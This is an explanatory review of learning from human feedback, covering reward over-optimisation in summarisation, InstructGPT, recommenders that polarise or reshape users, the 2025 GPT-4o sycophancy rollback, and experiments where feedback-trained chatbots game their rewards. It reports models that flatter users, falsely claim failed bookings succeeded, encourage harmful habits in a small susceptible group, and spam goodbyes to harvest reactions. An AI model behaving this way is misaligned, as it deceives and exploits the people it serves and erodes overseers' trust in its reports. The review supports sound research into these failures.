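The summarisation models learned from 60,000 choices each, and they mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But they slightly preferred the first three sentences of each text to the models' summaries, choosing them in 55% of comparisons for Reddit and 60% for news.

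Copying has an advantage, because a sentence taken from an article is usually true to it. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset and found 26 and 29 accurate for the model that copied, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. They had instructed raters to penalise false statements but not copying.

Raters preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written, and accuracy doesn't explain why. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were taking a shortcut, since checking whether a sentence appears in the article is quicker than judging whether a summary is good. The reward model then learned the shortcut. This resembles the case of the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, except that the summary raters had all the information they needed and too little incentive to use it.

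Agreement rates support this suspicion. When choosing the best of four outputs, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Raters agreed with each other and with the researchers only 38% to 46% of the time.

The most dramatic failure came from a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever raters would like least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also affected the KL penalty in a way that kept the language natural. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They proposed giving every rater a way to stop the process, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line. A TAMER or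 COACH trainer, who watches the learner continuously, would have noticed the problem at once.

### Better feedback for summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to improve the quality of the feedback. They trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because there were only two options and guessing would have given 50%.

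The team collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which took thousands of hours of raters' time. The smaller of its two feedback-trained models, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), beat the summaries written by Reddit users 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate those summaries, beat them 43% of the time. The larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, wrote longer summaries, but it still won about 65% of the time after the team corrected for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

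The correction matters because the reward model favoured longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was much better at detecting serious errors. When researchers swapped people's roles, it scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. Discarding the less reliable data generally did harm. Leaving out raters who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and even choices that raters were unsure about were still useful. In the translation study, by contrast, dropping inconsistent raters had raised agreement considerably, though that study did not test whether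 dropping them produced a better translation system.

### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimising a policy too far against a reward model. They trained a series of policies with smaller and smaller KL penalties and had people compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with further training the predicted score kept rising while people's actual preference for the summaries fell. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

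An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 70% of the reference model's summaries are ordinary, with a true quality of 0, and 29.9% are good, with a quality of 1. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 0.1% are odd summaries with a quality of −3, which the reward model wrongly scores at 3 because nobody ever compared one. The formula for the best policy then gives:

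| β | Share of odd summaries | Average predicted score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 90.5% | 2.81 | −2.63 |

The reward model correctly judges 99.9% of the summaries the reference model writes, so it would look almost perfect in a test on those summaries. But stronger training makes the summaries it misjudges common. A larger β limits the damage but gives up some of the possible improvement, and developers can't tell from the predicted score when to stop. They need new human judgements, as in Stiennon and colleagues' test.

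ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, had the same problem as learned rewards. When the researchers selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a lower level. Kreutzer and colleagues' reward model for eBay had shown a mild form of the problem in 2018.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any request with a model called InstructGPT. Most of their prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Contractors wrote answers to some of the about 13,000 prompts used to train the model by imitation, and ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT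 model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks that called for using only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Training the largest model with human feedback took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, which helps explain why other developers took up the method so quickly.

The trained models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original, substantially lowered the reward and never fully restored scores on two reading tests. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process worked better, though it didn't remove every decline.

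Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the instructions given to contractors. It often hedged when a question had a clear answer, and the researchers suspected that they had caused this by telling contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. They also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The models followed most harmful requests, as their training had encouraged them to do.

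### Raters, single answers and batches

Cobot and eBay learned from the people who used them. InstructGPT's customers supplied the questions, but contractors judged the answers and had to guess what each customer wanted. Paying raters solved the shortage of votes that Jaques and colleagues had faced, and it let researchers train and check the raters. But it also made the researchers' own views part of the data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect the preferences of the contractors, who mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the OpenAI staff who wrote the instructions.

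The unit of feedback also became smaller. The MIT chatbots still learned from how a conversation continued after each reply. Starting with the work of Ziegler and colleagues, the task ended after a single output. Researchers no longer had to divide credit between replies, but they also had no evidence of what a reply led to.

The move away from collecting feedback during training is the best documented of these changes, because the researchers who made it explained why. Ziegler and colleagues at first followed Christiano and colleagues' advice to collect feedback throughout training, and retrained their reward model 19 times as the policy changed. This seemed to improve summaries. Raters preferred them about 65% of the time to those of a model trained on comparisons collected in advance, although the researchers warn that single training runs vary a lot. It made no difference on the style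 tasks.

They still gave up collecting ratings continuously during training, for three practical reasons. A fault in any part of the system stopped all of it, errors were hard to trace while everything was changing at once, and by the time they identified a careless rater, the reward model had often already learned from that person's choices. Their compromise was to collect a large batch, train on it, and then collect another. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way, but the InstructGPT team mostly did not repeat the cycle.

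### What the reference lists show

A reference list records the work that researchers chose to acknowledge, which may be less than they had read. With that caution, the lists of five papers show how much of the earlier research the language-model developers mentioned:

| Paper | Teaching robots and game agents | Spoken dialogue | Translation | Search and recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | TAMER, COACH, Akrour, Wilson and others | One paper on dialogue control | None | None |
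| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Only the 2017 paper | Telephone systems from the Cambridge group | None | None |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Only the 2017 paper and later work | Recent chatbots, no telephone systems | The Heidelberg study of ratings and choices; simulated raters | One paper, as the source of a dataset |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Only the 2017 paper and later work | Recent chatbots, no telephone systems | The eBay study; simulated raters | Joachims on clicks; YouTube |
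| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Only the 2017 paper and later work | Recent chatbots, no telephone systems | The eBay study | None |

None of the five lists includes Cobot, NJFun or Sophie's Kitchen.

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues credits older work than its successors do. It says that its algorithm takes the same basic approach as Akrour's and that its way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. The 2022 InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, describes RLHF as "originally developed" for simulated robots and Atari games, and cites only the 2017 paper and a 2018 sequel. Readers who start with InstructGPT can easily conclude that the idea dates from 2017.

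Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to a different source, research on ranking search results, and cite Joachims and colleagues' eye-tracking study among others. The attribution is reasonable because search engines had been learning scores from pairs of results for years. This is the clearest acknowledgement of work before 2010 in any of the OpenAI language papers, and it concerns search engines rather than the robots and game agents that had learned from deliberate human teaching.

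Three of the lists include the translation studies as examples of training on human feedback. Both later OpenAI papers cite the eBay study this way, although training on its star ratings had worked no better than training on random numbers. Ziegler and colleagues cite the Heidelberg comparison of ratings and choices, but say they preferred choices because of their own early trials with raters and tests on artificial tasks. This partly answers Riezler's complaint that researchers assumed comparisons were better without testing it, though the paper gives no figures for those trials.

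### Why the older work dropped out

Paul Christiano is an author of all four OpenAI papers in the table, including the 2017 paper that cited TAMER and COACH and the three that left them out. The researchers had therefore not simply overlooked the earlier work.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that scale had made the older methods impractical. They describe TAMER's tasks as much simpler than theirs, and judge that learning only while a trainer gives feedback would be infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of practice. The argument is stronger for language models, because Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote two million outputs during training, far more than any trainer could read. Scale is a good reason to replace live feedback with a reward model but, as the drifting scores show, a weaker reason to ignore what the older studies found about people, because raters adjust their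 standards whatever the size of the model they are judging.

Separate research communities would also explain much of the pattern. In 2017 the agents were robots and game players, and the paper cites other work on both. Once the task was text, the citations changed to work on chatbots, translation and summaries. Authors usually compare their work with other attempts at the same task, and an experiment with a virtual dog has no obvious place in a paper on summarising Reddit posts. But the boundary was not firm, since Stiennon and colleagues also cited work on search engines.

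Engineering convenience explains the developers' methods better than it explains their citations. They gave it as their reason for using batches, and this explanation doesn't require assumptions about which papers they had read.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Nathan Lambert, Thomas Gilbert and Tom Zick trace the foundations of RLHF through economics, psychology and control theory, and argue that developers took over assumptions from these fields with little examination. One is that a person's preferences can be turned into a single number for a machine to maximise, and another is that different people's preferences can be combined in the same number. The Bradley-Terry formula builds the first assumption into every reward model in this line of work, and pooling raters' judgments builds in the second. InstructGPT's developers could not check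 the second very closely because, to save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference is always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group most.

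## When users' approval becomes the target: recommenders and the 2025 GPT-4o update

InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to other people's questions, whereas news and video sites learn from their own users, as do some chatbot developers now. Users' reactions cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is for. But a system that learns from its users also influences them, by choosing what they see and perhaps by changing what they want. Researchers had studied both effects in recommenders well before April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered its users.

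### Recommenders that train on their own effects

A site's records show what people chose from the items its recommender offered, so they reflect the recommender's influence as well as the users' taste. Retraining on those records as if they showed taste alone creates a feedback loop, in which the next version offers more of the same.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In every round ten new items appeared, and each user picked one item they had not used before. They chose the item with the highest

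score = value to the user × rank^(−0.8)

Rank is the item's place in the recommended list. Suppose a film that a user values at 0.5 comes first and a film they value at 0.9 comes second. The better film scores 0.52, so the user picks it. If it came third, it would score 0.37 and the user would pick the worse film.

The researchers measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the one the recommender considered most similar. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had used by the number at least one had used. Two users who had each used 50 items, 20 of them in common, would score 20/80, or 0.25. The researchers compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

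When a recommender was trained only once, it made users slightly more alike than the ideal recommender did, but the effect soon faded. When it was retrained every round, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal did. The effect grew with each cycle, without a matching gain in the value of what users chose. Users who became more like their nearest neighbour also tended to get less value. In a preliminary test, weighting the records to correct for the recommender's influence gave users more value and made them less alike. YouTube uses a similar idea to correct for its older systems' choices.

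### One user and a hundred items

In Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, the user's tastes change too. The simulated user has an interest score, μ, for each of 100 items, starting between −1 and 1. At each step the recommender shows five items, and the user clicks on each with probability

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

Clicking on an item changes the user's interest in it by δ, and seeing it without clicking changes that interest by −δ. Each item has its own δ, between −0.01 and 0.01. If δ is positive, clicking increases the user's interest.

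A user whose interest in an item is 0.9 clicks on it 71% of the time. With a δ of 0.008, each showing raises the interest by 0.008 × (0.71 − 0.29), or about 0.003 on average. As interest grows, clicks become more frequent and the growth speeds up. After about 380 showings the interest reaches 3, and the user clicks 95% of the time. Another item with the same δ and an initial interest of 0.2 could have followed the same path more slowly, but a recommender that always shows the current top five never shows it.

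Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps. All but the one that chose items at random quickly narrowed both their selection and the user's strongest interests to the five items that clicks reinforced most. A recommender given the user's exact interests changed them faster than two bandit algorithms that had to learn them. Adding a little noise to its choices sped up the change further by uncovering items whose appeal grew more quickly, while larger amounts of noise slowed it down.

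The best remedy was to keep exploring and adding new items. When five new items arrived at every step, users' interests stopped drifting under both bandit algorithms, but not under the recommender with perfect knowledge.

The simulation assumes that clicks change people's interests, so it can't show that they do. Even random recommendations slowly pushed the simulated user's interests towards extremes. The simulation is more useful for comparing recommender designs. The field studies that Jiang and colleagues cite have mixed results. On the film site MovieLens, the range of films that people were recommended and watched narrowed over time. On Facebook, people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit their exposure to opposing views, and several studies of online news found evidence against such narrowing.

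### Making users easier to predict

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that a system causes in its own incoming data. Some of these changes are welcome, as when a good collision alarm alters its own data by preventing crashes. The worrying ones raise the score without serving the purpose behind it.

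Setting the discount factor γ to 0, as TAMER's designers did, ought to prevent this, because a changed user only pays off later. Krueger and colleagues found that this protection can fail. They tested it with an agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect and receives these rewards:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

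Defecting always gives 0.5 more immediate reward, so an agent with γ = 0 should always defect and earn −0.5 per step. Always cooperating would earn 0, but only a far-sighted agent should discover this. A standard learning algorithm with γ = 0 did defect, as intended.

The researchers then trained many such agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a technique called population-based training. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still had a γ of 0. The selection step rewarded agents for the delayed benefits of their earlier choices. A company that tries out several recommenders and keeps the one with the best monthly figures could produce the same effect without intending to.

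On a simulated news site, population-based training improved click predictions and also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that other learners would benefit from any change it caused. This worked in simple tests but not on the news site.

### Polarising users to earn more clicks

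In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave a recommender a more explicit opportunity to influence its users. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Because field research had suggested that exposure to opposing views can harden people's opinions, each right-wing post in the simulation made this user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a 75% chance.

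Showing only left-wing posts should bring 12 clicks, since each of the 30 posts has a 40% chance of being clicked. Now suppose that showing eight right-wing posts first raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75%. Those eight posts bring 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing posts that follow bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The recommender learned this kind of strategy through Q-learning, which Sophie's Kitchen also used. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's side. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side in the second quarter and mostly posts from the user's own side in the second half. Centrists did not respond to this treatment, and the recommender showed them what they already liked. Retraining produced the same strategy each time.

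A much cruder rule got about as many clicks by choosing sources at random for the first ten posts and then staying with the one that had done best. In this simulation, a site would therefore have lost few clicks by using a policy that was not aimed at polarising people. But the reward counted only clicks, so it did not steer Q-learning towards such a policy.

### A penalty for changing preferences

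Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose judging each recommendation by more than one version of the same person's preferences. If x describes the item a user chooses and u describes their preferences, engagement is the product x · u. The recommender then maximises the sum over time of

x · u(now) + ν₁ x · u(start) + ν₂ x · u(natural)

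Here u(start) stands for the user's initial preferences. The "natural" preferences are those the user would have developed if shown random items, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty.

Suppose items and preferences are directions on a circle, so that x · u is the cosine of the angle between them. A user starts at 130° and would naturally drift to 120°. If a recommender moves the user to 270° and offers items there, current engagement is 1, but the other two terms are −0.77 and −0.87, so the total with equal weights is −0.63. If the recommender leaves the user at 130° and offers items there, the total is 1 + 1 + 0.98 = 2.98.

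Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users who behaved more predictably once they held certain preferences. Far-sighted recommenders optimized for future engagement, while short-sighted ones optimized only for the user's next choice.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
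| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but from choices its users would not have valued at the start. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the far-sighted recommender lost about 30%, which few companies would accept.

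The operators of a working site don't know how its users' preferences evolve, so the researchers also trained a neural network to predict this from past sessions. The network ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm. For one far-sighted recommender without the penalty, it estimated the total of the three measures at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender and is glad of it has moved away from their starting preferences, just as someone drawn into conspiracy theories has. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of caution, since nobody has a formula for deciding which changes are good.

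### How much of this happens to people

Chaney and colleagues kept their simulated users' tastes fixed. In the other experiments, the researchers built in the assumption that recommendations would change users. Krueger and colleagues made users' interests shift on their news site, and Kasirzadeh and Evans did the same with polarisation. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. These experiments are good evidence that ordinary learning algorithms will find a way to gain from changing users if one exists. They provide little evidence of how often one exists, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

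Field evidence is better on the narrower question of whether engagement matches what people say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2023) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected with those users would have seen in time order. The algorithm showed more emotional posts and more posts hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the algorithm's political posts.

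Ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. Asking people what they want is therefore not a complete remedy. The study measured a mismatch between engagement and preferences, but did not show that Twitter had changed anyone's preferences.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the chatbot version of this mismatch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, especially with overly flattering or agreeable answers. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI explained the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later.

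OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

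The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

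An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins 0.84 to 0.64. If it has 50%, the flattering answer wins 0.7 to 0.6. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

### What the tests missed

The update generally did well on automated tests before its release, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

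The A/B test used much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. The testers' unease was more informative because it didn't depend on the same measure.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates.

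In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Recommender research gives some reason for caution, because the far-sighted recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation changed its users most. Much depends on how a company measures satisfaction, since a user who looks back at last month's advice and judges it sound provides different evidence from one who merely keeps returning.

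### What OpenAI established about the cause

The two accounts establish that OpenAI added the thumbs signal, that its tests missed the problem and that it released the update despite some testers' doubts. They are less certain about the cause. The second account gives an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have played a part and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes retraining the model with only the thumbs signal removed, which would show how much that signal contributed.

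Commentators were quicker than OpenAI to name a single cause. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a change in the system prompt that may have been responsible. OpenAI's explanation concerns training, though the company did use the prompt to reduce the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI had attributed the behaviour to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. That claim is firmer than any in OpenAI's own accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The comparison fits the second account's description of the testing and release better than its explanation of the cause.

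### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The thumbs signal is a plausible cause partly because an earlier experiment had shown how training on such feedback can change a model's behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then held the next round.

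The researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which users might reward bad behaviour:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug abuse. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, but they could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
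- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

The booking case resembles the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. In both, people approved because they couldn't see the failure. Any user could be fooled this way, gullible or not. The advice about harmful actions is less realistic, because Williams and colleagues had the simulated users enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which they acknowledge is artificial.

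### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people who seek help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so in a further test only some of the therapy users did. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This also happened when the susceptible users were not described as gullible.

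Such a small group is enough because a model that can tell the groups apart can raise its average score by treating them differently. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one point with anybody else. Encouraging it in everyone changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96, while encouraging it only in the susceptible 2% raises the average by 0.02.

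Cobot's designers had given each user a separate learner so that the agent could suit different tastes. The language model also adapted to individual users, but it adapted to their weaknesses. Paid raters are harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, while a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has much more information about its users.

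The usual safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of it in some runs, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Before training, they also used another model to remove conversations that looked harmful, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began to steer users away from booking, for instance by questioning whether they should travel.

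Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the damage as well, with the trained models scoring about the same as the original. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. These benchmarks average over typical prompts, so they are bound to reveal little about behaviour that the model shows to only a few people. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour.

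No live users took part, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward such answers, only that the number need not be large. Similar training also made several versions of another model, Gemma-2, more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Han and colleagues tried to increase the heart-shaped Love reactions that live users gave Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples, after raising the share of Love reactions from about 0.1% to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. They then trained three versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but each gave Love a different weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

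| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only about 28 more reactions per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model fitted to paid raters' comparisons, so the table shows that users' reactions rose while responses did worse by raters' standards. Safety scores also fell. Users rarely react to a refusal with Love, so the Love model penalised some appropriate refusals.

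The answers became more cheerful without becoming longer, and the gains were largest in role play, relationship support and casual chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction, because people often gave one at the end of a conversation. The model with the highest weight on Love learned to exploit this, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies.

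This is over-optimisation, as in OpenAI's summarisation study, but in an unusual form. The chatbot gained reward by ending the conversation, whereas a recommender rewarded for viewing time gains by keeping people watching. The bad habit a system learns depends heavily on which reaction its developers count. Love reactions had looked like a good choice because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. A 10-point rise in the share of love reactions went with 8% higher odds of staying. But that correlation came from ordinary conversations, so it does not show that a chatbot which extracts more love reactions will keep more users.

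### The case for using live feedback

Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow rules written by researchers, while users know what they wanted from an answer. Raters also see only the prompts that a developer selects. Live feedback covers whatever people ask, keeps up with changes in how they use a chatbot, and can reveal preferences that the rules left out. OpenAI still considers this feedback valuable after the GPT-4o episode, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals the company was monitoring that weekend when it discovered the problem.

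Developers can use this information without training on it. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score answers from ten chatbot versions that they had not trained to attract Love reactions. The average scores correlated strongly (0.95) with the changes in Love reactions from live users. A developer could therefore spot an unpopular version before releasing it.

A developer who always releases the most popular version is still selecting for popularity. Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted agents learned far-sighted behaviour through this kind of selection. One round of selection is much weaker than training on millions of ratings, but repeated rounds would gradually favour flattery if nobody checked for it separately.

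Han and colleagues suggest a stricter way to combine the signals, which they had not yet tried. Developers would count Love only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, rather than adding it to the other scores every time. In the earlier example, the main signal gave the frank answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the flattering answer's Love score would not count, however many people liked it. This depends on flattering answers scoring low on the main signal, which comes largely from paid raters, who also take shortcuts and have blind spots.
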